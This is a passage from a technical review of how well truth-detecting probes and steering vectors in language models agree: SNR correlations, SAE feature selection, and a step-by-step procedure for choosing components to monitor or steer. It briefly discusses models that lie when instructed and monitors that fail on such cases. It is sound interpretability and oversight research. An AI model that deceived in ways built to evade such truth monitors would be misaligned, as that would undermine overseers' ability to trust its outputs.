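SNR and steerability had a correlation of 0.76 overall, and 0.69–0.86 in individual models on the truthfulness datasets. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. The rank correlation was 0.56 after controlling for the dataset and 0.72 after controlling for the layer, so SNR was less reliable at ordering the layers within a dataset.

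Part of the correlation may come from the length of the steering vector, which isn't normalized. If the model responds linearly, doubling μ doubles the slope and quadruples the numerator of the SNR formula. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator and denominator separately on the personality datasets, and the full ratio predicted steerability better in all but one model. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, although a comparison using vectors of equal length would be more convincing.

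In artificial activations with a known true direction, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely μ matched that direction, which suggests that a low SNR indicates a badly estimated vector. For example, suppose truth shifts one coordinate by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 1,000 other coordinates unrelated to truth vary with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads the first coordinate separates the classes almost perfectly. But with 100 examples per class, random differences in the other coordinates add a vector of length about √20 to μ, so its cosine similarity with the true direction is only about 1/√21, or 0.22. The same activations can therefore give near-perfect detection but a poor steering vector.

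Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. They intervened to measure steerability but didn't vary the separation to see whether steerability changed with it, so a third factor could drive both. They also tested only multiple-choice answers and didn't check whether steering made the models' writing worse. Their results support using SNR to choose which layers and datasets to try first, but don't show how to choose between heads or directions within a layer.

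Within a layer, a direction with a high detection score can have a relatively weak steering effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared directions in three models, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means.

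Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar division among SAE features in two Gemma models. Some features respond to particular words in the input, others make particular words more likely in the output, and few do both strongly. To identify the second kind, they amplified each feature on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely its associated words became, a causal test that takes little compute. Keeping only features that scored high on this test raised results on an independent steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

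### What each kind of component is good for

Prediction and causal effect are separate properties, so there are four combinations:

| | Changing it moves the answer as intended | Changing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts truth on balanced data** | monitoring, steering, and studying how the model judges truth | monitoring |
| **Does not predict truth** | steering, and studying how the model produces its answers | matched controls |

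*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Gemma-2-2B, though for properties other than truth. One direction both predicted and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. A probe perfectly separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, but steering along the difference in means made the model refuse less often and invent more. (Classifying by the length of the name's initial vector alone was 83% accurate, so the probe may have partly detected unfamiliar words.) A direction based on typical refusal words was better at making the model refuse but was only a weak detector. Among truth components, the general direction that detects truth in several domains but doesn't steer towards it belongs in the top right cell. The random heads that worked as well as selected ones after an optimised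 edit belong in the bottom left.

A system can use one component to decide when to steer and another to do the steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used a difference in means to steer models towards saying that they didn't know an answer. In the Llama model, this raised the abstention rate by 44 percentage points on errors that the model gave inconsistently, but also by 7 points on questions it had answered correctly. Steering only when a separate probe flagged the question kept 65% of the first increase and reduced the second to 2 points. But in the Gemma model, the probe prevented almost none of the added abstentions on questions the model had answered correctly.

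### A selection procedure

The steps below are in order, but monitoring and steering don't need all of them equally.

1. Decorrelate truth from its confounders in the data. Both uses need this step. To separate truth from compliance, for example, the data should contain equal numbers of true and false answers that obey the prompt and of true and false answers that disobey it.

2. Rank the candidates. For monitoring, the ranking should use performance on held-out examples. For steering, SNR can suggest layers, and gradients or brief interventions can then produce a shortlist within them.

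3. Check stability by repeating the selection on resampled data, for instance with the five diagnostics for H-neurons. Steering needs the same components or direction to recur, because the intervention will act on them. Monitoring needs only the scores to be stable, so switching between near-duplicates does no harm.

4. Intervene, with matched controls. Steering cannot do without this step. Monitoring can, unless someone also wants to claim that the component explains the model's answer. The probe should not be the judge of whether steering worked: adding αv to the activations changes its reading by α(w · v), where w is the probe direction, even if the answer stays the same.

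5. Test on new domains and on cases where the output and the truth differ, such as instructed lies, false personas and honest mistakes. For monitoring, this is the most important test, because a detector that only follows the output will fail it. Steering needs it too, because the same push can have opposite effects. In the lying model above, pushing t towards "true" makes the model say "false".
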